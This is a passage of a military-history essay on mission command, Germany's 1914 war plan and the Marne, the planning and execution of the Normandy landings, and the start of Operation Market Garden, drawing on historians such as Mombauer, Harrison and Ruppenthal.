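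Moltke responded by taking back some of the freedom he had given. From then on, only royal orders assigned roads to the armies. After 11 August headquarters controlled the First and Second Armies more closely, while the Third, farther away, kept its freedom. On 18 August, at Gravelotte, Steinmetz attacked head-on before the decisive flank attack had begun, and his troops suffered very heavy losses. Moltke loosened control again for the pursuit that followed the battles near Metz. How much he delegated thus depended on how closely the armies had to work together.

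The General Staff's published case studies were lenient toward officers who acted on their own initiative. Sonnenberger found no judgment in them of Steinmetz's march to Spicheren. The staff praised Prince Frederick Charles for deciding on his own to attack the Danish position at Missunde in 1864, although the attack failed with nearly 200 casualties and was made where Moltke had thought a crossing very difficult. It also singled out Constantin von Alvensleben of the Guards, who marched to the battle of Königgrätz without waiting for orders. General von Bonin, by contrast, had permission to start early but waited for his superior's instructions and lost hours. Sonnenberger concludes that the staff wanted officers to act without fear of criticism in hindsight. This leniency probably encouraged initiative, but it gave readers little help in distinguishing Alvensleben's decision from Steinmetz's.

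### From the regulations of 1888 to *Truppenführung*

The infantry regulations of 1888 extended the principle to junior officers. A battalion commander was to give each company a mission and step in directly only when an obvious misunderstanding threatened to send the battle in the wrong direction. Emperor William II signed a foreword that threatened officers with forced retirement if they restricted the freedom the regulations allowed. He wanted breaches of the parade-ground rules punished, but mistakes about the section on battle corrected through teaching.

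From the 1890s on, German writers called this way of commanding *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", though they also used several competing terms. They were arguing with officers who preferred uniform procedures. Wilhelm von Scherff, one of the critics, feared that so much freedom would break up an infantry attack, which depended on cohesion under fire.

The regulations of 1906 were meant to answer both sides. If events had overtaken an order, the subordinate had a duty to change or disobey it, report that he had done so, and accept full responsibility. This did not mean he could act as he pleased. The regulations also treated neglect as a worse fault than a mistake in the choice of means. *Truppenführung* ("Handling of Combined-Arms Formations"), a manual prepared by a group under General Ludwig Beck and issued by the army in 1933, repeated this rule almost unchanged. It also states,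 in keeping with Clausewitz's doubts about rule-books, that regulations can never contain all the lessons of war.

### How consistently German officers practised it

Some officers doubted the practice even while the regulations were in force. The German series that contains the Cherry Hill example quotes the rule that higher commanders must leave the choice of means to subordinates. In The Tactical Notebook's translation, it then asks whether all commanders obey the rule or whether they distrust their subordinates' abilities. Other officers used the freedom but neglected the duties that came with it. In East Prussia in August 1914, General Hermann von François ignored an order to defend Königsberg and attacked the Russians at the border. He won and was not punished. According to Sonnenberger, his army headquarters found out about the attack when the corps artillery asked for more ammunition.

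Historians disagree about when the practice began. Sonnenberger traces it to the reformers who rebuilt the Prussian army after its defeat by Napoleon in 1806. David Stahel, drawing on Stephan Leistenschneider's research, dates it to the reforms that followed Prince William's regency in 1858. A royal order in December 1858 warned superiors against intervening too soon.

They disagree more sharply about how common it was. In 1942 a US War Department analysis credited German success in Poland partly to the initiative of commanders at every level. Marco Sigg's later study of three German divisions in the Second World War found that independent action in battle was the exception. Better communications and the German habit of leading from the front let senior officers supervise their subordinates closely. Between the wars, German military journals had already debated whether radio made independence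 less necessary. It does if the main reason for delegating is that messages are slow, but it helps much less, and makes interference easier, if the reason is that the officer on the spot sees more than his superior.

A German training document of 1944 put adherence to orders at about 95% and deviation at about 5%. The low rate of deviation could mean that commanders kept tight control, which would count against the legend, or that their orders left plenty of room, since an officer whose order states only an aim can choose his own method and still be obeying it. Sigg's finding about close supervision is better evidence for tight control.

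Sigg found that senior commanders were more inclined to go beyond their orders, which he attributed partly to ambition, rivalry and resentment of higher authority. Stahel reached broadly similar conclusions in his research on the panzer generals. If they are right, independence was most common at the level where it could do the most harm, as Steinmetz had shown.

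## Germany's war plan in 1914 and the loss of alternatives

The chief of the German General Staff in 1914 was Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, a nephew of the man who had planned the wars of 1866 and 1870. He faced a harder problem than his uncle had, because France and Russia had been allies since the early 1890s and the German army was too small to attack both at once. The staff therefore planned to defeat France within weeks and then turn on Russia. By the summer of 1914 it had no other deployment ready.

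### Schlieffen's memorandum of 1905

The idea came from Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, in a 1905 memorandum on a war against France that historians later called *The Schlieffen Plan*. Schlieffen thought a frontal attack on the French fortresses from Belfort to Verdun had little chance, because an army could besiege them from only one side. He proposed to go around them to the north, through Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, and to keep attacking the French left flank until the whole French army was pressed back against its own fortresses and the Swiss border.

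For this he assembled 23 army corps and 12½ reserve corps north-west of the river Moselle and left five corps on the other side, a ratio of about seven to one. The smaller force was to attack Nancy and tie down as many French troops as it could. If the French did not respond, two of its corps would go by rail to the right wing in Belgium.

In *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, Stein (2021) writes that Germany intended to destroy the French army around forty days after mobilization, and that planning each day's destination made the war look like a war by timetable. Schlieffen's text is looser, with no dates and several possible French responses: a counterattack, a stand on one of several river lines, or a retreat behind the Marne or the Seine. But he examined these cases mainly to show that they need not matter. Whatever the French did, the Germans should "alter their operational plan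 as little as possible", and the French would have to turn back to meet the greater danger, which is the kind of confidence the elder Moltke had warned against.

Schlieffen did find one serious limit. If the French fell back, the Germans would have to surround Paris, which he reckoned would take 13 of the 33½ corps in the advance. He predicted that the army would then be "too weak to continue operations in this direction". He proposed raising at least eight new corps on mobilization, but was unsure how many the railways could carry to the right wing. He was also writing about a war with France alone, at a time when defeat by Japan and a revolution had crippled Russia.

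### What the younger Moltke changed

Annika Mombauer, in the collection *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014), traces how Moltke altered this scheme after he took office in 1906. He decided to leave the Netherlands neutral, as a "windpipe" through which a blockaded Germany could still trade. But the two armies on the right, some 600,000 men with their horses and supplies, now had to enter Belgium through a corridor only a few kilometres wide, next to the fortress of Liège. Moltke planned to seize Liège by surprise in the first days, preferably before any declaration of war. Keeping the Dutch neutral therefore took away most of the time that diplomats might have used to prevent the war.

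He also put eight corps in Alsace and Lorraine, because intelligence suggested that the French would attack there. This made him more flexible than Schlieffen in one respect. He wrote that the march through Belgium was only a means, and that if the main French army came out into Lorraine, the Germans should fight it there. But he was less flexible in another respect, because from 1910–11 the plan no longer provided for moving the Seventh Army, on the far left, to any other part of the front.

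The largest loss came in April 1913, when the staff stopped updating the Eastern Deployment Plan, a second scheme it had maintained for some years for sending the main army against Russia. The plan made sense only if France stayed out of the war, at least at first, and Moltke was convinced that France and Russia would mobilize together. Georg von Waldersee, who said he had helped to draw up the deployment, explained that a single plan avoided "half measures". As Stein observes, Germany could no longer fight Russia without first fighting France.

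Moltke's forecast was reasonable and saved his officers a great deal of work. But he judged the eastern plan only by how likely the staff was to need it in a war. A government also needs alternatives in the days before a war, when it is still finding out what its neighbours will do.

### Whether there was a "Schlieffen plan"

Terence Zuber, a former US Army major, challenges much of this story in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*. He argues that former General Staff officers made up the famous plan after the war to explain their defeat. In his view, German planning was flexible and basically defensive, and in 1914 Germany was reacting to the offensive plans of France and Russia. Zuber counts seventeen journal articles in the dispute since 2001, several of them his own rebuttals.

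Mombauer answers the claim that the Schlieffen plan was invented in the 1920s with documents from before and during the war. In December 1912 Moltke told the chancellor that Germany would have to violate Belgian neutrality to take the offensive against France, without presenting this as a response to any French move. After the defeat on the Marne, the Bavarian general Karl von Wenninger wrote in his diary that Moltke and his subordinates could only turn the handle and run "Schlieffen's film", and were helpless when the roll stuck.

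The evidence is strongly against Zuber on the intention to attack France. His argument about the legend is stronger, and Mombauer concedes that disappointed officers created an allegedly foolproof version of the plan after the war. One of them, Hermann von Kuhl, who had been chief of staff of the First Army in 1914, declared in 1920 that Schlieffen's plan would inevitably have brought victory if the army had followed it. This in effect denies the maxim, because it blames the failure on the people who departed from the plan. Schlieffen's own pages on Paris are the best argument against Kuhl's claim. Mombauer prefers the term "Moltke plan" for the 1914 plan, which was derived from Schlieffen's but adapted to different enemies.

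### 1 August 1914

Germany ordered mobilization at 5 p.m. on 1 August. The younger Moltke described what followed in *Erinnerungen* (1922). He wrote his account in November 1914, after losing his post, and his widow published it to defend him, so it is hardly neutral.

Moltke was driving back from the palace when he was recalled to find Kaiser William II and the chancellor delighted by a telegram from the German ambassador in London. It reported that Britain would pledge to keep France out of the war if Germany refrained from any hostile act against France. The Kaiser concluded that the whole army could march east. Moltke answered that this was impossible, because the deployment of an army of millions took a full year of laborious work and could not be improvised. If the Kaiser insisted, Moltke said, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men with nothing to eat. The Kaiser replied, "Your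 uncle would have given me a different answer," and Moltke admitted that the remark hurt.

Moltke's second argument was that France was already mobilizing, and he did not believe anyone could stop it from attacking a German army that had gone to Russia. He wanted the French to hand over the fortresses of Verdun and Toul temporarily as a guarantee, but the others rejected this as an insult to Britain. He eventually persuaded the Kaiser to let the deployment run as planned, and promised that once it was complete he could send as many troops east as the Kaiser liked. Germany accepted the offer but told London that for technical reasons its army must first deploy on the French frontier as well. The offer turned out to rest on a misunderstanding by the ambassador, and late that evening the Kaiser let Moltke proceed.

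Moltke's claim that moving the army east was impossible offended the railway officers. Hermann von Staabs (1925), a former head of the General Staff's railway department, replied for them in *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts"). According to Barbara Tuchman's summary, reprinted by Weapons and Warfare, he used charts and graphs to show that, given notice on 1 August, he could have moved four of the seven western armies east by 15 August. A reader of the book, quoted on the same site, found that Staabs argued in general terms, did not use the details of the old eastern plan, and mostly wanted to clear his department of blame for the attack on France.

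Staabs also planned for an easier move than the Kaiser had asked for, since the Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east and Staabs left three armies to guard the west. A partial move of that kind may well have been feasible, and it would have met some of Moltke's fear of a French attack. But the eastern plan was by then more than a year out of date, and no one in the room had a worked-out version to propose. Because the staff had not kept it current, Moltke could present the move as technically impossible, when he would otherwise have had to argue from his distrust of France, a political judgment that the chancellor could have debated with him.

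### How far timetables caused the war

The best-known name for this argument comes from *War by Timetable*, a short 1969 book by the British historian A. J. P. Taylor. According to this argument, no government wanted a general war, but each had a mobilization schedule it dared not delay, and following these schedules led them all into one.

In a memorandum of 28 July 1914, printed in *Erinnerungen*, Moltke predicted that if Austria marched into Serbia, it would face Russia too and have to mobilize the rest of its army. That would make a clash with Russia unavoidable and oblige Germany to mobilize for its ally, and France would then join Russia. He added that Germany's military position was getting worse every day as its neighbours prepared. The German schedule was more dangerous than the others because it included a surprise attack on Liège, so mobilizing meant invading neutral Belgium almost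 at once.

But Stein points out that Germany's political leaders explicitly approved the army's operational planning behind these schedules, and so submitted to it voluntarily. The chancellor had known since 1912 at the latest that the plan led through Belgium. Schlieffen and both Moltkes had urged a preventive war at one time or another, and the younger Moltke remarked in December 1912, "the sooner, the better". Mombauer concludes that the military leadership wanted a war before Germany's enemies grew any stronger. If she is right, the railways explain why the crisis left so little time to reconsider, but not why Germany's leaders were willing to run the risk. Moltke had also decided, only sixteen months earlier, to do without a second timetable.

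### From Belgium to the Marne

For a month the plan seemed to work. The Germans took Liège, though the forts held out longer than the staff had hoped, and by the end of August their right wing was deep in northern France. Moltke had meant the First Army, under Alexander von Kluck, to pass west of Paris. Kluck instead turned south-east to pursue the retreating French, and Moltke accepted the change. The turn took the army east of Paris and left its right flank exposed to the city.

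Moltke could do little to control this. His headquarters was in Luxembourg, far behind the right wing, and messages reached the armies slowly by wireless. In early September he sent the right wing no new orders for about two days. He had also sent two corps to East Prussia, where the Russians had invaded sooner than expected. The troops in the west had marched and fought for weeks in the summer heat. Stein writes that the Germans gave up the offensive because of poor communication, too few divisions and the severe exhaustion of the troops.

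On 5 September a new French army came out of Paris and ran into Kluck's flank guard. Kluck pulled his corps back to face it, which opened a wide gap between his army and Karl von Bülow's Second Army, and British and French troops began to move into the gap. On the 8th Moltke sent a staff officer, Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, to visit the armies. Hentsch carried only spoken instructions, and historians still argue about how much authority they gave him. He found Bülow ready to withdraw. On the 9th he reached the First Army and told Kuhl, in Moltke's name, that it must retreat as well, and both armies withdrew.

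German writers found it convenient to blame Hentsch. The historian Holger Herwig, in an account reproduced by the blog Magistoria (2020), writes that a whole school of officers considered his order the real "miracle of the Marne", and that the German official history, usually sober, gave about fifty pages to his mission. Strange History (2014) reports that one of the Second Army's leaders later imagined Germany negotiating an armistice by October if a French sniper had shot Hentsch on the way. This is not absurd, since Kluck's army was holding its own that day. But there was a real gap in the German line, and an official inquiry in 1917 cleared Hentsch of exceeding his powers. The reliance on one lieutenant colonel's judgment was more a failing of headquarters, which had no better way of learning what its armies were doing.

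### Joffre's redeployment

France's war plan, Plan XVII, failed faster than Germany's. The French armies assembled along the eastern frontier, and Joseph Joffre, the commander-in-chief, then sent them into Alsace, Lorraine and the Ardennes, where they suffered very heavy losses. According to Clare's school-history site, Joffre abandoned the plan on 24 August, about three weeks into the war.

The next day he ordered a new force, soon called the Sixth Army, to assemble beyond his left wing. Trains brought divisions across France from Alsace and Lorraine while the armies in the north were still retreating. The Sixth Army began to gather near Amiens, had to fall back on Paris, and was in position to strike Kluck's flank on 5 September. The German staff had foreseen such a move. In the deployment plan Mombauer describes, the eight corps on the German left were supposed to pin the French there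 and keep them from moving to the other wing.

Some of the contrast has little to do with planning. Joffre was falling back towards Paris, where the main railway lines met, and the lines behind his front were intact. The Germans were marching away from their railheads, and troops from Lorraine could reach their right wing only by a long detour through Belgium. Joffre could also drive to his army commanders and talk to them. French soldiers kept their spirit through a long retreat, which no staff could have planned. Wenninger wrote home on 9 September, in a letter quoted by HistoryNet, that he was surprised they could attack so desperately after ten days of defeats.

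The German staff could still improvise. At the end of August it moved two corps across Germany to East Prussia, much as Moltke had told the Kaiser it could once the deployment was over. But Moltke and Joffre saw the need to change course at different times, and had different means left to do it. Plan XVII settled where the French armies would assemble and left the campaign largely to Joffre, so he could drop his offensive and keep the staff and railway organization that had served it. His defeats also forced him to change course. Moltke's plan depended on one quick victory, and Stein notes that nobody had ever worked out its second half, the war in the east. The German armies were still gaining ground every day until early September, and people are slow to give up a course that seems to be succeeding. Moltke began moving troops from his left wing to his right more than a week after Joffre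 had shifted his own, and they arrived too late for the battle.

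## The Normandy landings of 1944: what was planned and what happened

The officers who began planning an Allied invasion of north-west Europe in 1943 had no commander and were not certain the operation would take place, whereas the German staff in 1914 had a finished plan and no alternative to it. The American and British chiefs of staff set up the planning staff in January 1943, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Strategic Background of Overlord* (Overlord was the invasion's code name). EBSCO notes that the British general Frederick Morgan became head of the planning staff in March, before anyone had named a supreme commander, and that by July his staff had written a plan of more than a hundred pages. The chiefs approved it in August.

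Morgan proposed to land three divisions, each with well over ten thousand men, near Caen in Normandy. He could not ask for more because the chiefs had fixed the number of ships and men available to him. An early text of the plan, reprinted on the website The RAF at Omaha Beach as *The Operation "Overlord" Plans*, assumed that the Germans would wreck and probably block any port before losing it, so the armies would have to bring in supplies over open beaches for a long time.

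### From three divisions to five

General Bernard Montgomery, who was to command the assault's ground forces, heard a briefing on the plan on 3 January 1944 and objected to its narrow front. *Cross-Channel Attack*, Gordon Harrison's official US Army history of the invasion, explains in its chapter *Overlord Revised* that Morgan's planners had wanted a heavier assault for months but had no authority to demand the landing craft. One of them later summed up Montgomery's message as a demand for five divisions or another commander. Most of the staff were relieved that someone had finally forced a decision, including some who disagreed with him about the width of the front.

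The new plan widened the front from twenty-five miles to about forty, with five seaborne divisions. The fifth was to land on a beach code-named Utah, on the Cotentin peninsula, so that the Americans could reach the port of Cherbourg sooner. Montgomery wanted Cherbourg badly, partly because he distrusted the two artificial harbours that engineers planned to tow across the Channel in sections, which nobody had tried before.

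Landing craft were the hardest part to find. The larger assault needed another 47 LSTs (ships that could run up on a beach and unload tanks through the bow), 72 large infantry craft and 144 tank craft. Dwight Eisenhower, by now supreme commander, accepted a delay from 1 May to 1 June to gain a month's production. In March he also gave up a landing in southern France that he had wanted to make at the same time. A difference of five percentage points in the share of vessels fit to sail could decide whether the assault had enough, so the staffs argued over what share to assume. The British assumed 85% for craft and 90% for ships, and the Americans assumed 90% for tank craft and 95% for LSTs. In fact, 97.6% of the British vessels and 99.3% of the American ones took part, so the cautious estimates had left the navies with a small reserve.

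Admiral Bertram Ramsay, the naval commander, found a similar gap in gunfire support. The British had no more warships to spare for the American beaches, so in March he asked for American ships. Three battleships, two cruisers and 34 destroyers arrived in April and May.

### Tide, light and moon

The planners then had to choose a day. Naval gunners and bomber crews needed daylight to hit the defences, but more daylight before the landing gave the Germans more time to fire at the fleet. The planners allowed between 30 and 90 minutes of light before H Hour, the moment of the first landing.

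The tide narrowed the choice further. At low water the troops on Omaha, the other American beach, would have to cross about 300 yards of open sand, and rocks blocked the approach to some British beaches. At high water the sea would cover the obstacles the Germans were planting on the tidal flats, so engineers could not clear them. Landing craft also needed a rising tide to float off after unloading. The planners compromised on landing three hours before high water.

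Light and tide suited the landing on three days in each fortnight. The parachutists also needed moonlight, which reduced this to three days a month. The first such days after 1 June were the 5th, 6th and 7th.

### Rehearsals and deception

From September 1943, most of the American assault troops trained at a special centre at Woolacombe in Devon. The assault companies split into sections of thirty men, because that was how many a small landing craft could hold. Each section had its own riflemen, wire-cutters, bazooka, flame-thrower, mortar and explosives, so it could attack a concrete pillbox without waiting for the rest of its company.

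Full rehearsals followed at Slapton Sands, also in Devon, as Harrison describes in his chapter *The Sixth of June*. At the end of April nine German torpedo boats attacked a convoy in Exercise Tiger, sank two LSTs and damaged a third. About 700 men died; the US Navy counted 638 and an army historian 749. The force rehearsing for Utah lost more men that night than in the invasion itself, and Eisenhower reported that he had no LSTs left in reserve. Harrison found that the exercises produced only minor technical improvements, so their value must have been mostly as practice.

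The Allies tried to make the Germans expect the main landing near Calais. They invented an army group in south-east England and bombed two coastal batteries elsewhere for each one they bombed in the invasion area. The extra bombing protected the secret but left fewer bombs for the real targets. On the morning of 6 June, several senior Germans, including Gerd von Rundstedt, the commander in the west, thought they were probably facing a diversion. Rundstedt nevertheless ordered an armoured division towards Caen before dawn and told another to get ready. Hitler's headquarters held both back until four in the afternoon. The deception may have contributed to that delay, but Harrison at least partly blames a muddled chain of command.

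### The decisions of 4 and 5 June

Eisenhower had set the landing for 5 June. On the evening of the 3rd his chief meteorologist, Group Captain J. M. Stagg, forecast high winds and very low cloud for the 5th. When the commanders met again at 4.30 the next morning, Montgomery was willing to go ahead, but Eisenhower postponed the landing by a day. He thought his advantage on the ground was very slim and that only command of the air made the operation sound, so he would not land troops if the aircraft could not fly. A prearranged signal turned back convoys that were already at sea.

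That evening Stagg reported that the weather would clear briefly. Ramsay told the others they had half an hour to decide. If the American ships sailed for the 6th and had to turn back again, they could not be ready for the 7th. The next suitable tide was on 19 June, when there would be no moon, and in the meantime thousands of men who knew the plan would have to come ashore. Air Chief Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the air forces, still doubted that the bombers could operate through the cloud. At 9.45 p.m. Eisenhower gave the order, saying "I don't like it, but there it is". A final review of the weather charts after midnight did not change the decision.

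The planners had prepared for a one-day delay, with a deadline for choosing it and a signal for ordering it. The second decision was a gamble, but waiting would have been worse than anyone in the room could have known. *Busting the Bocage* (Doubler, 1988), a US Army study of the fighting inland, records a major storm on the invasion beaches from 19 to 23 June.

The Germans had no weather stations to the west and could not have forecast the break in the weather. Their navy cancelled its patrols for the night, and Erwin Rommel, who commanded the army group on the coast, was at home in Germany. Two of the three division commanders in the Cotentin had left their troops to attend a war game in Rennes, and American paratroopers killed one of them on his way back.

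### The parachute drops

The American plan began to fail during the parachute drop. More than 13,000 parachutists of the 82nd and 101st Airborne Divisions left England in 822 aircraft, and cloud and anti-aircraft fire scattered them across the Cotentin. By the end of the day the 101st had assembled about 2,500 of its 6,600 men. The 82nd reported that it controlled 40% of its infantry and 10% of its artillery. A week earlier Leigh-Mallory had warned Eisenhower that casualties would probably exceed 50%. The two divisions lost about 2,500 killed, wounded and missing on D-Day, according to a count made that August.

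The 101st's main task was to seize the inland ends of the causeways that crossed flooded ground behind Utah. One battalion commander set off with about 200 men for the two southern causeways. His regimental commander had lost touch with him and sent another fifty men to Pouppeville, a village at the end of one of those causeways. The division commander knew about neither group and sent a third group of about forty men. The third group reached Pouppeville first, cleared it by noon and met the troops coming up from the beach. Sending three groups to do one job was wasteful, but each commander could act alone because he knew which places the landing depended on.

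The same knowledge did not help at La Fière, where the 82nd had to capture a crossing over the river Merderet. A company of about 75 men fought its way over the causeway in the early afternoon. It then went on to join the battalion most of its men belonged to, instead of holding the far bank. The Germans counterattacked before reinforcements could take up positions, and the Americans lost the crossing.

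### Utah and Omaha

At Utah the first troops came ashore almost 2,000 yards south of their planned landing point, because smoke hid the landmarks and a current pushed the boats along the coast. None of the sections could carry out the task it had rehearsed. The officers reorganized their men into company-sized forces, took the nearest exits from the beach and moved inland. Engineers cleared the whole beach of obstacles in an hour. The 4th Division lost fewer than 200 men that day. Part of this was luck, since the defences were much weaker there than at the planned landing point.

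The landing at Omaha nearly failed. Aiming through cloud, 329 heavy bombers delayed their release by several seconds to avoid hitting the boats, and their 13,000 bombs fell as much as three miles inland. Allied intelligence had missed a full German infantry division, the 352nd, which had been in the coastal zone for almost three months. In the eastern half of the beach, crews launched 29 of their 32 amphibious tanks about 6,000 yards out. The tanks floated inside raised canvas screens, and the waves sank all but two. The other three reached shore only because a jammed ramp had kept them aboard their landing craft. In the western half, officers with the same equipment and much the same sea judged the water too rough and changed the plan, having the tanks carried all the way in. Enemy fire still destroyed half of the sixteen tanks at the far western end, but two other companies landed without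 loss.

The infantry were supposed to clear the roads off the beach within two hours so that vehicles could follow, but they had not opened any by then. One company of the 116th Infantry lost about two-thirds of its men before they reached the sea wall, although the regiment was the only one to have taken the training course at Woolacombe twice. Only three of the sixteen bulldozers could work. Engineers blew six gaps in the obstacles but could mark only one before the tide covered them.

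The men who got off the beach climbed the bluffs between the roads, usually in groups smaller than a company. Second Lieutenant John Spalding led 23 men to the top and attacked a strongpoint from behind, which helped open the first road for vehicles. The thirty-man sections had the right tools for this kind of fighting, but they had trained for one particular stretch of beach, so many no longer knew where they were when the current carried them elsewhere.

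Naval guns did much of what the bombers and tanks were meant to do. Destroyers came within a few hundred yards of the beach and fired at whatever positions they could see. Ramsay's request in March had helped put enough ships there, but the bold decision to bring them so close was made on the day. By about 11.30 engineers had made gaps beside one road and the last organized defenders there were surrendering. By nightfall the Americans held a strip at most a mile and a half deep. Their corps had lost about 2,000 men, a figure Harrison calls a guess.

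A prepared alternative helped the landing at Omaha but harmed the Rangers at Pointe du Hoc, a few miles to the west. Three companies of these specially trained raiders were to scale the cliffs and destroy a battery of six heavy guns. A larger Ranger force waited offshore with orders to follow if it heard that they had succeeded and otherwise to land at Omaha. Silence would therefore trigger the alternative, whether the assault had failed or was only delayed. The assault started forty minutes late. Hearing nothing, the larger force assumed that the assault had failed and went to Omaha, where one battalion landed almost intact and joined the push up the bluffs. The Rangers on the cliffs had in fact succeeded. They found the guns unguarded in a field and wrecked them, but then held out for two days without the expected reinforcements, by which time only about ninety could still fight.

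### Caen

British and Canadian troops made the deepest advances of the day but stopped about two miles short of Caen, which they were meant to capture by nightfall. Caen mattered because it opened on to flat country where the Allies could build airfields and the Germans could use tanks. The American Battle Monuments Commission's *The Normandy Campaign* dates the city's fall to the week of 19–25 July.

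The Germans had planned for a landing here too. A reserve regiment near Bayeux had often practised a counterattack towards Crépon, which is exactly where the British broke through. But at four that morning the regiment had been ordered to march west because of a false report of a large parachute landing. New orders took an hour to reach it, and the men then had to travel back almost twenty miles, partly on bicycles and in French lorries that kept breaking down. When the main body arrived at about 5.30 p.m., the British already held the ground from which it was supposed to attack, so the practice was of no use.

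### The harbour and the hedgerows

A storm that began on 19 June, less than two weeks after the landing, wrecked the American artificial harbour off Omaha. Doubler reports that shortages of key supplies hampered the fighting that followed. But the Americans went on unloading across the open beaches, and in mid-September their supplies still came ashore only there and at Cherbourg. This was partly improvised, because the scale was new, and partly planned, because Morgan's staff had assumed in 1943 that the armies would rely on beaches for a long time. *The OVERLORD Logistical Plan*, a chapter of Roland Ruppenthal's official history of American supply, lists turning the beaches into a temporary base among the tasks of the landing, so the troops and equipment for that work were already there.

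Inland, the Americans were much less ready. Their sector was full of hedgerows, earth banks averaging about four feet high with dense bushes and trees on top. The banks enclosed fields about 200 by 400 yards, and the Germans dug machine guns into the corners of each field and aimed mortars at the open ground. Allied planners knew about the hedgerows, but Doubler concludes that American commanders were so busy with the landing that they did little to prepare for the fighting after it. In a survey after the battle, not one officer in a hundred said he had known what the country would be like. The army had also learned in Tunisia and Sicily that its tanks and infantry worked badly together, but it had not fixed this.

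The plan called for the Americans to hold a line from Lessay through Saint-Lô to Caumont by 20 June. They needed about another month to take all of it. In the meantime, divisions worked out their own drills for taking one field at a time with infantry, tanks and engineers together. Soldiers welded steel teeth, often cut from German beach obstacles, to the fronts of tanks so that a tank could break through a bank instead of climbing it and exposing its thin underside.

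None of this was in the invasion plan. Doubler credits the leaders' earlier training, common sense and knowledge of their equipment. He borrows the British historian Michael Howard's argument that armies usually get their peacetime doctrine wrong, because only combat can test it, and that the side that corrects its mistakes sooner gains the advantage. If Howard is right, some of the effort armies put into plans would be better spent on learning faster. The hedgerow fighting partly supports his argument, although the Americans would have had less to learn under fire if someone had studied the ground properly in the spring.

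### The timetable to the Seine

The invasion plan also contained a timetable for the whole campaign. Soldiers call the day of an attack D-Day, so D+20 is the twentieth day after it. The Allies expected to reach the river Seine by D+90 and to stop there for at least a month while they built up supplies. Ruppenthal compares the timetable with events in *The Tyranny of Logistics*, from his second volume:

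| Line | Planned | Reached by US forces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| D+20 line in Normandy | D+20 (26 June) | D+49 (25 July) | 29 days late |
| River Seine | D+90 (4 September) | D+79 (24 August) | 11 days early |
| German border near Aachen | D+330 (May 1945) | about D+100 (mid-September) | about 230 days early |

For seven weeks the Allies fell further behind schedule. Then the Americans broke through the German line at the end of July and covered ground in thirty days that the plan had allowed seventy days for. They went from the Seine to the German border in about three weeks, although the plan had allowed 240 days.

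The supply system could have coped with the armies reaching the Seine eleven days early. But for most of the summer the Allies held no ground beyond Saint-Lô on which to build depots, pipelines and railways, and afterwards engineers could not extend them as fast as the tanks advanced. By the time the armies reached the Seine, they had used up their operational reserves. Eisenhower then decided to keep going because the German army in front of him was collapsing. Ruppenthal agrees that stopping would have been folly.

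The planners had thought they could support twelve American divisions at the Seine on D+90. On that day the supply services were supporting sixteen divisions 150 miles beyond the river. They took trucks from newly arrived divisions, leaving those divisions unable to move, and ran convoys day and night on reserved roads. By late September the round trip on the northern route was 686 miles. Even with these measures, about 11,000 tons a day were reaching the forward areas in mid-September, while the forces there needed more than 13,000 just to keep going. Some units hijacked supplies meant for others. The tanks and trucks were wearing out, and most of the spare parts were still in Normandy. Montgomery launched his airborne attack towards Arnhem at this point.

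The lack of ports made the shortage worse. Planners had counted on landing nearly 14,000 tons a day in Brittany by D+90. In early August the commanders sent most of the Third Army east after the retreating Germans instead of into Brittany, and by D+90 the Americans held only one of the planned ports there, Saint-Malo.

Harrison describes the later stages of the timetable as "frames of reference for future planning", with no tactical force. Generals treated them that way, but supply officers could not, because they had to request trucks, depot troops and port equipment months ahead and needed a date to work from. Supply belongs to both of Moltke's categories, deployment and operations, since an army has to order its transport as early as it draws up its railway timetables, but how much it needs depends on how the fighting goes. The planners knew supply was a weak point. They had predicted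 a shortage of trucks even at the timetable's slower pace and thought the plan had no margin. They lacked a detailed plan for a sudden German collapse in the summer and the truck companies to carry it out.

### Planning or material superiority

The Allies' greater resources, rather than their planning, may explain their victory in Normandy. On 6 June the American Ninth Air Force alone flew almost 3,000 sorties, against about 500 by the whole German air force. The German 352nd Division lost about 1,200 men at and around Omaha and had almost nobody to replace them. Harrison thought that command of the sea and air gave the scattered infantry on Omaha time to recover. He also warned that saying a successful operation followed its plan does little to explain why it succeeded.

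The objection is right that Allied superiority made up for many mistakes. At Omaha the Americans lost 27 of 32 tanks in one launch and 26 guns during the day, and they still held the beach. A less well-equipped army with the same plan would probably have failed to hold it.

The Allies were not superior everywhere at once. They had plenty of divisions in England but too few craft to carry them, so the number of men who reached the beach on the first morning depended on the arguments over craft from January to March. The rest of the campaign gives some idea of what superiority achieved where preparation was poor. At the beginning of July, by Doubler's count, the Americans had the equivalent of thirteen divisions in Normandy against about 30,000 German combat troops with some 80 tanks, and they still spent most of the month fighting from field to field. Bad weather and good defensive ground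 partly explain the slow progress, so the comparison is rough. September is a clearer case. The Americans had far more supplies in France than the Germans facing them, but most were in Normandy, up to 450 miles behind the front.

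## Arnhem, September 1944: holding to a plan against the evidence

The airborne attack that Montgomery launched towards Arnhem on 17 September 1944 is a standard example of commanders holding to a plan despite warnings. In the operation, code-named Market Garden, three airborne divisions were to seize a chain of bridges in the Netherlands (Market), and the British Second Army was to drive north over them and across the Rhine (Garden). The operation failed to relieve the British 1st Airborne Division at Arnhem, the last bridge, and Ritchie (2024), in *Arnhem*, a study of the air reconnaissance, describes the division as "effectively destroyed".

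The Allies were short of transport that month but had an airborne army waiting in England. MacDonald, in *The Decision To Launch Operation MARKET-GARDEN*, counts eighteen earlier airborne plans. Three came close to launch, but in most cases ground troops were about to overrun the objective first. Meanwhile, the chiefs of the US Army and its air forces kept pressing Eisenhower to use airborne troops deep in enemy territory. MacDonald compares the idle divisions to coins burning holes in a pocket. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American armies in northern France, preferred to keep the aircraft for supply. He had already lost six days of deliveries, averaging 823 tons a day, to preparations for a drop at Tournai, which his own troops captured first.

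Montgomery chose Arnhem on 4 September for an operation called Comet, in which one division was to take all the bridges. After two postponements he replaced it on the 10th with Market, and the landings began a week later. By comparison, Morgan's staff had started work on Normandy more than a year before the invasion.

### What had to go right

Arnhem lay nearly 70 miles beyond the front. The ground troops had to cross three large rivers to reach it, and the last stretch was a single narrow road raised above fields full of drainage ditches. Montgomery's staff knew there were too many crossings and that the Germans could easily block the few roads. The ditches ruled out a mass glider landing next to the Arnhem bridge, so the division had to land some distance away and lose time getting to the bridge.

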